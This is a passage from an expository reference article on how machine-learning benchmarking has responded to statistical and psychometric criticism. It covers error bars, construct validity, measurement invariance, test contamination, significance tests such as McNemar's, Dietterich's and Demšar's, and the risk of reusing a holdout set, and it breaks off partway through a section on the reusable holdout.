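# How Machine Learning Has Taken Up Criticism from Statistics and Psychometrics

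## The four criticisms and how uptake is judged

In machine learning, a branch of computer science, programs improve at a task by working through examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Researchers call the finished program a model, and since the late 1980s they have compared models mainly by ranking their scores on the same test. Two other disciplines had worked with test scores for much longer. Statisticians study how far a number computed from a sample may be from the true value. Psychometricians, who build and check examinations, intelligence tests and personality questionnaires, study what conclusions a score supports about the person who earned it.

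Statisticians and psychometricians have long had four recurring complaints about how machine learning researchers report and interpret scores. Scores appear without error bars, so readers cannot tell whether a model's lead is real or due to chance. Few people have checked whether a test measures the ability it is named for, or whether the same score means the same thing for different kinds of test-taker. A model may also have been exposed to the questions before the test. Researchers have acted on some of these complaints far more than on others.

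### From training data to leaderboard

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt reduces the method to splitting the data in two, letting model builders do whatever they like with one part, and ranking their models on the other. The first part is the training set, and the second is the test set, or holdout. Because the builders keep the test set out of training, a model cannot score well on it by remembering answers.

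According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026), a benchmark has four components: a learning problem, separate training and test data, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from 1998, has all four. The problem is to tell which digit, from 0 to 9, a small image shows. The data usually consist of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and the metric is the share of test images that a model gets wrong. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website for several years. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) reproduce the February 1999 version in the textbook chapter *Datasets*. A linear classifier got 12.0% of the images wrong, a method that labels each image by the most similar training images got 5.0% wrong, and the best neural network got 0.7% wrong.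 Current methods get about 0.13% wrong, so researchers treat MNIST as solved and have moved on to harder tests.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, changed part of this arrangement. Developers train them on enormous amounts of web text, and a benchmark for them is often only a test set. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, and a model's score is the percentage it answers correctly. Hardt remarks that technology executives now recite this number to their shareholders.

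Nobody recites it out of interest in those 14,042 answers. People want to infer something larger from them, and the criticisms bear on that step. Freiesleben and Zezulka write it as $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$: a measurement M on a set of models F, together with some assumptions A, yields an inference I. The most modest inference is that the average error on the test set,

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

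is close to the error the model f would make on new items of the same kind. Here $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\ell$ the penalty for the gap between that answer and the model's. Three conditions suffice for this: the test data are independent of the model, which among other things rules out training on them; the items are independent draws from one population; and there are enough of them. Weaker conditions will sometimes do. Bolder inferences, for instance that a high scorer can reason, or that it knows more law than a graduate, need assumptions that no sample size can supply.

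### How much would the score move with other items?

This question comes from sampling theory, the part of statistics that deals with estimating a whole from a part. Opinion pollsters use the same theory when they attach a margin of error to a survey. Suppose a model answers n items and gets a proportion p of them right. With a different n items from the same pool, p would have come out a little higher or lower. The standard error measures the typical size of that movement:

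$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The formula follows from counting each right answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0, so that the average is p. A right answer lies 1 − p above the average and occurs with frequency p, while a wrong answer lies p below it and occurs with frequency 1 − p. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is therefore $p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$. Averaging over n independent answers divides the variance by n, and taking the square root returns the result to the units of the score.

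If a model scores 85% on 1,000 items, the standard error is the square root of 0.85 × 0.15 / 1,000, or about 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 82.8% to 87.2%. Over many new samples of items, about 95% of intervals built this way would contain the model's true accuracy. A second model's score of 86% falls inside the interval, which is a good reason to hesitate before calling that model better. A full test would use the item-by-item differences between the models, since both answered the same items.

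The size of the benchmark matters a great deal. The same 85% carries very different uncertainty on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, and on MMLU:

| Items | Benchmark of that size | Standard error at 85% | 95% interval, either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 | HumanEval | 2.8 points | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | (the example above) | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
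| 5,000 | MATH | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 14,042 | MMLU | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many items. It also depends on the score, and on 1,000 items it is largest, about 1.6 percentage points, for a model that gets half of them right.

An error bar of this kind depends on an assumption that a sceptic may reject. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an unseen, infinite "super-population" of questions. Someone who cares only about these particular 1,000 items doesn't need that assumption, because for them the items are the whole population and there is no sampling error, but hardly anybody cares only about the items. A stronger objection is that benchmark makers seldom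 sample at random. They collect what they can find, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that data collection in machine learning has followed no established theoretical framework. The interval accounts only for sampling error, on the assumption that the questions were drawn at random.

It also does not address the other three criticisms. A mathematics test with 14,042 questions has a very narrow interval even if the questions are badly worded.

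### Does the test measure the ability in its title?

Psychometricians discuss this as construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept its makers or users say it measures. That concept, such as mathematics achievement, depression or self-esteem, is called the construct. Later discussion of the idea goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". One of its sample questions is whether a test called "interpretation of data" really measures reading ability, quantitative reasoning or habits of answering.

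A pupil who can do the sums but reads slowly will lose marks on a mathematics paper full of long word problems, and a teacher who sees only the total will take this for a weakness in mathematics. The *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations in education, psychology and measurement, uses this case in its chapter *Validity* to illustrate construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in score that come from something other than the construct. A test can also fail by leaving out part of the construct, as an anxiety questionnaire does if it covers only bodily reactions and ignores feelings, thoughts and situations.

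This is harder to check than error bars, because no one has an answer key for anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology examination. That would fit the claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, but it would fit academic ambition as well. In further imagined results, X correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition explanation look weak. Psychometricians call it convergent validity when tests of the same concept agree with each other, and discriminant validity when those tests agree with each other more than with tests of other concepts.

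In machine learning, the doubt concerns benchmarks with labels such as "reasoning" or "general intelligence". Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace how this vocabulary grew. The 2020 paper introducing MMLU described the test as measuring knowledge that a model had picked up in training. In 2024, the paper introducing a successor test listed MMLU among benchmarks for general intelligence, a description the original paper had not used.

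### Does a score mean the same for different test-takers?

A test has measurement invariance when people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Two groups can still have different average scores on such a test, because they may differ in the trait itself.

Education Week (2010) described a study in which researchers simplified the English in mathematics word problems and randomly gave pupils within each class either the original or the simplified version. The simpler wording helped English learners most, helped other pupils with weak language scores less, and made virtually no difference to proficient readers. The same score on the original version therefore understated an English learner's mathematical ability but not a proficient reader's.

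Testing agencies check each question for the problem, which they call differential item functioning (DIF). An item has DIF when two groups score differently on it even though, in the words of the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education, "they are matched for proficiency".

The technical concept comes from William Meredith, a psychologist at Berkeley, who defined it in a presidential address to the Psychometric Society. In the published version, *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* (1993), he argued that fairness in hiring and admissions requires a strict form of invariance, and that bias in an item probably depends on traits unrelated to the purpose of the test. The second argument ties invariance to construct validity, and the wordy mathematics item lacks both. But a test can have invariance without construct validity. For example, a test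 titled "intelligence" that covers only vocabulary might work exactly the same way for two groups and still need a different title.

When the test-takers are machines, the groups may be families of models, or models and people. Comparing models with people is more tempting because a language model will answer a human exam. Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a human exam to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may return a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died. They also point out that nobody gives the SAT, an American university entrance test for older teenagers, to young children.

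### Had the model seen the items?

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. Human examinations have a similar problem. *Testing and Data Integrity in the Administration of Statewide Student Assessment Programs* (2012), a guide from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American professional body for educational testing, lists practices that can inflate scores, including drilling a class on live test items and previewing the test. Zara's *Defining Item Compromise* (2006) explains that prior knowledge of the items may raise a score above the test-taker's actual competence. The score then partly reflects memory of those questions and is a poorer guide to how the test-taker would do on others.

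Hardt applies the crammer comparison to language models, where a worse model may beat a better one because its training happened to include more material like the test. This can happen without bad intent, because a public benchmark's questions spread across the web, where developers may collect them along with other training text. Campolo (2025) argues in *State-of-the-Art* that very large datasets make it hard to know whether they include test data, and so undo the strict separation of training and test data that once seemed to guarantee the holdout method.

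Contamination is only partly an outside criticism, though, because machine learning has long had its own rule against it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote a 1973 textbook on pattern recognition, the forerunner of today's field, that already treats "testing on the training data" as a familiar mistake from earlier work. The same passage warns of a subtler fault, "training on the testing data", in which a researcher repeatedly refines a classifier based on its results on the same test set. This is adaptive reuse, and it lets the test shape the model even though no test item enters the training set. A standard statistics textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis.

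Examiners try to protect test items from exposure. NCME's *Position Statement on Test Security* (2019) holds that security breaches undermine the validity of the intended interpretation of scores. It calls on test sponsors to keep the content secure, search the answers for irregularities and follow up every suspicion. Machine learning practitioners instead put their test sets on the internet for everyone to download. According to Hardt, that openness, which statistical doctrine forbade, was part of how benchmarks came to drive the field. Both sides could agree that a model should not train on the test, but they disagreed about who should be allowed to see it.

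### Four levels of uptake

A field that has "taken up" a criticism may have done anything from citing it in passing to changing its rules, so uptake is graded here on a four-level scale. The scale was created for this reference, and neither discipline uses it.

At the lowest level of uptake, researchers discuss the criticism in papers, but ordinary practice does not change. At the second, the remedy is available in common evaluation software. At the third, a conference, journal, leaderboard or standards body requests the remedy but sets no fixed penalty for omitting it. At the highest, the remedy is binding, and a claim made without it is rejected.

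Each criticism has a different remedy. The remedy for missing error bars is an interval beside the score. For construct validity, it is evidence that the test measures what people take it to measure. For invariance, it is a comparison of how the items function across groups of test-takers. For contamination, it may be a search of the training data for test items, or questions that no model can have seen.

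Error bars show why tools and use need separate levels. Miller noted in November 2024 that Inspect, a framework for running tests on language models, had a built-in function for the standard error, but in the same paper described error bars as "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks. At the other end of the scale, machine learning's holdout rule is a fair example of a binding rule, since hardly any reviewer would accept a classifier's accuracy on its own training images as evidence that it works. Examination bodies want rules in their own field to be just as binding. NCME, for example, recommends that legislatures and agencies that sponsor or regulate tests require testing programmes to have security procedures.

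A criticism need not move through the levels in order, and it can be at different levels in different places at the same time, such as at an academic conference and in a company's announcement of a new model. A high level does not prove that outsiders caused the change. Machine learning researchers developed the rule against testing on training data themselves, for example. They have also sometimes had good reasons for not taking a criticism further, so a low level does not prove stubbornness. The merits of a criticism are a separate matter from how far anyone has acted on it.

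## 1985 to 2011: Benchmarks spread and significance tests follow

Machine learning's habit of ranking models by test score came largely from one funder. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for research for the US military, was the main patron of artificial intelligence until the 1980s. It gave large grants to a few university laboratories and asked for little measurement in return. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) quotes a history that DARPA commissioned, according to which programme managers judged the work by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations.

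John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pleaded for more rigorous evaluation in his 1984 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In 1988, Paul Cohen and Adele Howe published a manifesto on how to evaluate AI research. Koch and Peterson think it came too late, because the field had already failed to deliver on its promises and its funding was shrinking.

### DARPA's speech contests

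DARPA tried out a new way of measuring progress on speech recognition. Funders had mostly avoided the field since 1969, when John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its attraction to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline". In 1985 the programme manager Allen Sears, who had only a small budget, proposed a competition. Each team would write a program to transcribe speech, and DARPA would score it by the share of words it got right on recordings that no team had heard. The winner would receive the grant, but every team had to disclose its methods. DARPA named the arrangement the Common Task Framework. Critics called the contests "bake-offs", and one speech researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade.

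Charles Wayne, who had just moved to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University entered a program that followed rules written by people. The company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recordings which words most likely produced a given stretch of sound. BBN's model won narrowly. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical model beat the rule-based program by a clear margin.

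Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but theory-minded linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's models. The contests ended that argument, even though everyone involved knew the score was crude. It counted a missed "the" as heavily as a missed name and ignored grammar and meaning.

After 1987 a sceptic could reasonably have attributed a narrow win to luck. A second contest with more teams addressed that doubt at least as well as a significance test on the first would have, because the test could only have accounted for luck in which recordings DARPA chose. The contests' results were still limited to transcribing words and did not show whether statistical models understood language, which DARPA had not set out to test.

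The idea of a common test was older than DARPA's contests. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many of its principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 doctoral thesis on recognising handwritten characters. Highleyman also sent the dataset to other researchers by post. According to Moritz Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, such tests had some use in the 1960s and "hibernated throughout the 1970s". DARPA, working with the US standards agency NIST, added the authority and money to get people to take part.

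The practice then spread to information retrieval and computer vision. Conferences began to run competitions without DARPA or NIST, and companies began to sponsor them. The University of California, Irvine (UCI) maintained a public repository, which held more than 100 datasets by the mid-1990s, so that anyone with a new method could compare it with published results. Koch and Peterson, who argue that benchmarking helped lead to the later dominance of deep learning, report that a record score eventually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publication at the main venues.

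Pat Langley, the first editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, called for broader experiments in a 1988 editorial, "Machine Learning as an Experimental Science", and expanded it with Dennis Kibler into a workshop paper the same year. They wanted much more testing, but thought an experiment worthwhile only if it helped explain why a learning method succeeded or failed. Among other things, they advised researchers to vary a method's settings and measure the effect on artificial data. They mentioned significance tests only briefly. Papers of that period often plotted learning curves, which show how accuracy rises with the number of training examples. Tables of final scores, which omit that information, later largely replaced the curves.

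### Comparing two systems on the same items

Speech researchers were also among the first in the field to ask how large one system's lead over another had to be before anyone should believe it. Gillick and Cox (1989), in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, recommended a test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar had published in 1947 in the psychometrics journal *Psychometrika*.

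McNemar's test uses only the items on which two systems disagree. Suppose that systems A and B answer the same 1,000 items. Items that both get right, or both get wrong, do nothing to separate them. On 60 items only A is right, and on 40 only B is right, so A leads by 20 items, or two percentage points. If the systems were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a fair coin, and the test measures how far the split is from even:

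$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|60-40|-1)^2}{60+40} = \frac{361}{100} = 3.61$$

Subtracting 1 corrects for the fact that counts are whole numbers while the theoretical curve is smooth. If the two systems were equally good, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, and by convention researchers call a difference statistically significant only above that value. A's lead falls just short. Statisticians often report the p-value instead, the probability of a result at least this uneven if the systems were equally good. Here it is about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

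The same two-point lead would be convincing if the systems disagreed less often. If only A were right on 30 items and only B on 10, the test statistic would be 361/40, or about 9.0, with a p-value below 0.003. A calculation that treated the two scores as coming from separate tests would not take into account how often the systems disagree. For scores of 85% and 83%, it would put the lead at about 1.2 standard errors in both cases, which is not significant.

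The coin-toss reasoning assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake on one item does not make a mistake on another more likely. Gillick and Cox thought McNemar's test was most appropriate for programs that recognise isolated words. In connected speech, a program that misrecognises one word is more likely to get the next one wrong, so they proposed a matched-pairs test that allows for dependent errors. Marcus (1989), in *Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets*, suggested further tests that use the program's confidence in each answer as well as whether the answer was right.

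### Many comparisons on the same few datasets

McNemar's test is for one comparison between two systems. By the 1990s a typical paper on classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, made dozens of comparisons, because the UCI repository made them so easy. Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, took as an example a study that had compared fourteen variants of known methods on eleven datasets. The researchers had set each of the 154 results against a default classifier and counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. Even if none of the variants were really better or worse than the default, they should have expected 154 × 0.05 = 7.7 significant results. The probability of getting at least one was

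$$1-(1-0.05)^{154} = 0.9996.$$

They would have needed a threshold of about 0.0003 for each comparison to bring that probability down to 5%. This is the Bonferroni adjustment, which in its simplest version divides the usual threshold by the number of comparisons. Salzberg acknowledges that some real differences will no longer count as significant after the adjustment.

The 99.96% figure assumes that the 154 comparisons are independent, and Salzberg points out that they can't be if methods share the same test data. The expected count of 7.7 false results holds even without independence, because expected values add whether or not the comparisons are related, but it assumes that each test has its nominal 5% false-alarm rate. The study's t-tests, which Salzberg thought wrong for this kind of data, may well have had a higher rate.

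An author who makes 154 comparisons can correct for them, but not for the comparisons other researchers make. Salzberg imagines 100 researchers who each compare two equally good algorithms. About five will find a significant difference at the 0.05 level and publish it, while the others move on. Drug researchers guard against this by repeating the study with a new sample. Rerunning an algorithm on a fixed benchmark returns the same number, so only new data would help.

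Tuning makes the problem worse. Researchers repeatedly adjust a program's settings to improve its score, and Salzberg counts each adjustment as a separate experiment. Someone who tries ten combinations of settings should therefore lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.005, but hardly anyone keeps count. An easy remedy is to set aside part of the training data for tuning. In a 1996 survey that Salzberg cites, only 3 of 43 neural-network studies in leading journals had done this. Setting data aside also doesn't correct for earlier researchers having tuned an algorithm on the same public data.

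Salzberg also doubted that good results on the UCI repository were strong evidence about other problems, because its datasets were not a random sample and many were easy. But a public repository "keeps the community honest", Salzberg wrote, because others can check the results, and researchers can use it to check quickly whether a new idea is plausible. An idea that does badly there may still be good, but its creator has to find another way to show it.

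### How often do the tests raise false alarms?

A significance test at the 5% level should give a false alarm in 5% of the cases where two methods are equally good. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998), Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, checked whether the tests in common use kept to that rate. He studied the common situation where a researcher has two learning algorithms to compare and too little data to set aside a separate test set.

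Researchers usually responded by reusing the data. The most popular method was to split the dataset at random into training and test parts many times, record the difference in error rates each time, and run a t-test on the differences. A t-test divides the average difference by its estimated standard error, which it calculates as if the differences were independent. They weren't, because the same items appeared in many of the test parts. Each additional split therefore shrank the estimated standard error without adding new data.

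In the simulations, Dietterich drew 1,000 datasets of 300 examples each. The two imaginary algorithms had the same overall error rate, but each was stronger on a different half of the population, so a dataset with too many examples from one half would make one algorithm look better. Dietterich also used two real algorithms, a decision tree and a method that copies the label of the most similar known example. On each of three problems, Dietterich made the better one worse until their average error rates matched, so that any significant difference would be a false alarm.

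| Test | How the data are used | False alarms (target 5%) | Dietterich's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled t-test | Many random splits | Far above target, and rising with the number of splits | Never use it |
| Difference of two proportions | One split, with the two error rates treated as independent | Above target in some simulations, acceptable on the real problems | No reason to use it uncorrected |
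| Ten-fold cross-validated t-test | Ten parts, each serving once as the test set | Up to about twice the target | Use it only if missing a real difference would be the worse mistake |
| McNemar's test | One split, disagreements only | Never above target | Use it if the algorithms can run only once |
| 5×2 cross-validated t-test | Five random halvings, each half serving once as the test set | Acceptable | Use it if the algorithms can run ten times |

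Ten-fold cross-validation, the third method in the table, avoids overlapping test sets, but any two of its training sets still have eight of the ten parts in common. The 5×2 test was Dietterich's own remedy. A researcher splits the data into halves at random, trains both algorithms on one half and tests them on the other, and then swaps the halves. This gives two differences in error rate, and from them a variance, $s^2$, the sum of their squared distances from their mean. After five such halvings the researcher computes

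$$t = \frac{d_1}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}s_i^2}},$$

where $d_1$ is the very first difference. If the first difference is 4 percentage points (0.04) and the five variances average 0.0004, t is 0.04/0.02 = 2.0. That is below the 2.57 needed at the 5% level, so the difference is not significant.

The numerator uses only one of the ten available differences because of what Dietterich had found in earlier trials. Averaging over related folds sometimes gave a badly wrong estimate of the difference, and these estimates caused the false alarms. He chose five repetitions as a compromise, because fewer left the variance too noisy and more made the lack of independence worse.

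Dietterich called all these tests approximate and heuristic, and warned that his conclusions rested on two algorithms and three datasets. On one problem where the algorithms differed by about ten percentage points, the tests with acceptable false-alarm rates detected the difference only about a third of the time. With datasets this small, a nonsignificant result is very weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

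Ethem Alpaydın's *Combined 5 × 2 cv F Test* (1999) reported that this remedy was flawed too, because its result could change with factors that should not matter. The paper proposed a version that combines several of the differences. Nadeau and Bengio worked out a correction for the variation that comes from the choice of training set, which most tests ignored.

Ten years after Dietterich's paper, Japkowicz's *Classifier Evaluation* (2008) still described accuracy, ten-fold cross-validation and a paired t-test as the usual strategy for evaluating classifiers, and noted that critics had attacked it "to little avail".

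### Ranking many methods over many datasets

Most papers compared algorithms across several datasets, but Dietterich had left open how to do so. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) began by tallying how researchers made these comparisons. Its survey covers five years of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main meetings, and includes only those that compared at least two methods.

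| Year | Papers comparing methods | With some procedure for an overall comparison | With deviations or confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 19 | 53% | 32% |
| 2000 | 45 | 44% | 42% |
| 2001 | 25 | 44% | 48% |
| 2002 | 31 | 26% | 42% |
| 2003 | 54 | 45% | 19% |

The numbers did not improve steadily, and an "overall comparison" could be as simple as counting the datasets on which a method won. Authors who used significance tests mostly ran t-tests on one pair of methods after another, and only a few papers a year applied the Bonferroni adjustment.

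When comparing two algorithms, some authors counted only the wins that were statistically significant on the individual dataset. Demšar showed that this discards evidence. If algorithm A beats algorithm B on all of 1,000 datasets but never by a significant margin, any one win could be luck, though it is very unlikely that all 1,000 are.

Demšar recommended ranks instead. On each dataset the best method gets rank 1, the next best rank 2, and so on, and the researcher averages each method's ranks over all the datasets. Ranks avoid the awkward question of whether a gain of one point on a medical dataset equals a gain of one point on a dataset of flowers. A test devised by the economist Milton Friedman in 1937 then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would allow. For k methods, N datasets and average ranks $R_j$, the statistic is

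$$\chi_F^2=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2-\frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right].$$

It is zero when all the methods have the same average rank, and it grows as the ranks move apart. If it is large enough, the researcher goes on to ask which methods differ. Two of them do if their average ranks are at least one critical difference apart:

$$CD = q_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The value of $q_\alpha$ comes from a table and depends on the number of methods. For five methods at the 5% level, it is 2.728. With 20 datasets, the square root in the formula is $\sqrt{30/120} = 0.5$, so the critical difference is 1.36. A method with an average rank of 2.0 is then significantly better than one with 3.5, but not significantly better than one with 3.2. Halving the critical difference would take 80 datasets.

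Demšar's worked example compares four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 datasets. The default version had an average rank of 3.14, and the best tuned version had 1.96. Friedman's test showed that the versions were not all equal, but the largest gap between two versions was 1.18, below the critical difference of 1.25 needed for significance, so the data could not show which versions differed. If the researcher had planned from the start only to compare each tuned version with the default, there would have been fewer comparisons to correct for, and the critical difference would have been 1.16. The best tuned version would then have been significantly better than the default. The same scores can therefore lead to different conclusions depending on which comparisons the researcher planned, and a reader can't see that plan in a table of results.

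Demšar also introduced a diagram that places each method on a line by its average rank, with a thick bar joining methods that do not differ significantly. García and Herrera (2008) followed with more powerful procedures for comparing every method with every other. The diagrams became especially common in time-series classification, the labelling of sequences such as heartbeats or sensor readings. Researchers in that field share a large archive of small datasets, which suits a procedure that counts each dataset as one observation. The procedure is much less suitable for a paper with two or three large benchmarks, because so few observations rarely produce a significant result.

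### Objections to the tests

Some people who worried about benchmark scores did not think significance tests would help. In "Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress", also from 2006, the statistician David Hand argued that simple methods usually do almost as well as sophisticated ones, and that the remaining gap is often smaller than the uncertainties a benchmark leaves out. A bank's loan applicants change over time, so a classifier built on last year's applicants soon faces a somewhat different population. A significance test can show that a half-point gain is real for the population the test set was drawn from, but not that it will hold for next year's applicants. This objection matters most where gains are small. It was less relevant to image recognition after 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet competition with an error rate more than ten points below that of its nearest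 rival.

Chris Drummond of Canada's National Research Council attacked the tests in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)* (2006). Drummond concluded that the field had ignored most of the advice in Langley's editorial and kept only the hypothesis testing. Reviewers, Drummond complained, accepted papers with marginal gains because the gains were statistically significant, and turned down novel ideas for insufficient evaluation. Interest had also declined in qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether a person could understand a classifier, which early researchers had cared about a great deal.

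Drummond's other objections concern what a test can prove. Like an error bar, a significance test assumes a random sample, and some benchmark data are plainly not one. In the UCI repository's dataset on splice sites, the places where a cell cuts and joins genetic material, half the examples are positive, compared with about one in twenty in real DNA. A test also can't detect an unfair comparison. Authors often tuned their own method carefully and ran the rival with its default settings, a habit that the computer scientist Eamonn Keogh called "crippling the strawman". A highly significant difference may then come from the tuning. Finally, a p-value does not measure the size of a difference, and with enough data even a trivial difference becomes significant.

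In the short term, Drummond proposed replacing significance tests with confidence intervals, so that readers could see how small many of the gains were. Beyond that, Drummond wanted to let experimenters choose their own methods, provided they justified the choice.

Drummond's complaint that tests had become almost compulsory fits poorly with Demšar's survey, in which at most about half of the papers contained any overall comparison. But the survey covers only one conference and ends in 2003, so reviewers may have become stricter afterwards, and Drummond gave no count. It seems that many reviewers asked for a test but no rule required one, which counts as a request on the scale of uptake.

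In *Warning*, Drummond and Japkowicz (2010) called benchmarking with statistical tests an addiction, which researchers practised like a ritual, with fixed rules for the measure, the datasets and the test. Japkowicz and a student had designed an algorithm for data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). It was significantly better than its rivals by the field's usual standards, and their paper on it won a prize at a conference in 2008. But the NIH would not consider the algorithm, because it was probably not truly better than the others.

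Machine learning researchers adopted significance tests while researchers elsewhere were still arguing about them. Drummond traces the dispute back more than sixty years and through psychology, education, political science and wildlife research. One problem is that the standard procedure mixes two incompatible theories. The statistician Ronald Fisher tested a single hypothesis, that there is no effect, and counted a small p-value against it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson saw a test as a choice between two hypotheses. Researchers mostly follow Neyman and Pearson's procedure but interpret the result as Fisher would have. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared the practice in psychology to "ritualistic handwashing".

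In 2016 the American Statistical Association published a statement on p-values, the first time it had taken a position on a specific statistical practice. It warned that a p-value is not the probability that chance alone produced the data, and that nobody should base a scientific conclusion only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. Even Salzberg's 1997 paper had made the first mistake, in a footnote that defined a p-value as the probability that a result occurred by chance. The alternatives the association listed included confidence intervals, which Drummond had recommended to machine learning researchers ten years earlier.

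## 2012 to 2019: The warning about reused test sets and the replications

A p-value or an error bar is trustworthy only if the researcher chose the analysis before seeing the data, which is why the textbook rule is to use the test set only once, at the end. During the 2010s, researchers who built image classifiers publicly broke this rule thousands of times on two datasets.

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, best known for a yearly competition from 2010 to 2017 in which programs sorted images from part of the collection into 1,000 categories. Most papers developed and tested their models on the same 50,000 images. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with tiny pictures of ten kinds of thing, such as frogs, trucks and ships. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt cites a count of more than 15,000 papers with CIFAR-10 results, which leaves out the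 many evaluations behind each paper. Model builders often tried a new design on CIFAR-10 and scaled it up to ImageNet if it did well.

### How reuse misleads a careful analyst

In 1983 the statistician David Freedman published a simulation, now known as Freedman's paradox, in which standard methods found strong relationships in pure noise. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains the paradox with a hypothetical study of blood pressure. A researcher knows how much people eat of several hundred foods, none of which affects blood pressure. In any sample, a few of the foods will correlate with blood pressure by chance. The researcher keeps those, fits an equation that predicts blood pressure from them, and runs the usual test of whether the equation predicts better than chance. The result tends to be significant because the researcher chose the foods and tested the equation using data from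 the same people.

Salzberg's correction for many comparisons does not solve this, because it requires a count of the comparisons. The count would have to include every analysis the researcher would have run if the data had come out differently.

Computer scientists worked out how unreliable a test set could become through reuse. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) asked in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* how many questions one sample can answer accurately when each question may depend on earlier answers. Their companion overview, *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, gave the ImageNet competition as an example of such reuse.

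The easy case is a list of k models fixed before anyone sees a score. For one model, the probability that its score on n items is off by more than ε is at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For k models, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most k times as large:

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 10,000 items and 1,000 models, this falls to 5% when ε is about 0.023, so all thousand scores are probably within 2.3 points of their true values. Because the margin depends on k only through its logarithm, a million models would raise it only to about 3 points.

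The worst case is far worse if each model may depend on earlier scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose an attacker submits 1,000 sets of random guesses on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no items. Each set scores about 50%, give or take half a point. The attacker discards the sets that scored below 50% and answers each item with the majority vote of the rest. The remaining sets agree with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined submission would score about 57% on this test and 50% on any other. With four times as many sets of guesses, the false gain roughly doubles.

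Only the last submission in this attack depends on earlier scores, and that is enough to make the error grow with the square root of k. The general formulas, without their constants, compare as follows:

| Situation | Worst-case error grows like | With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Models fixed in advance | $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$ | about 0.03 |
| Models chosen after seeing exact scores | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | about 0.3 |
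| Models chosen after seeing scores from the Ladder | $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ | about 0.1 |

The constants in the formulas matter, since the voting attack gains 0.07 rather than 0.3. The formulas also describe worst cases. A researcher who tunes an image classifier is not trying to extract the answer key, so the formulas show that reuse could make a benchmark unreliable, but not that this had happened.

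### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Hardt thought it was hopeless to forbid adaptive analysis, as statisticians had usually done. Preregistration, for example, requires researchers to specify the whole analysis ahead of time. The alternative was to limit how much information researchers could get from the test set.

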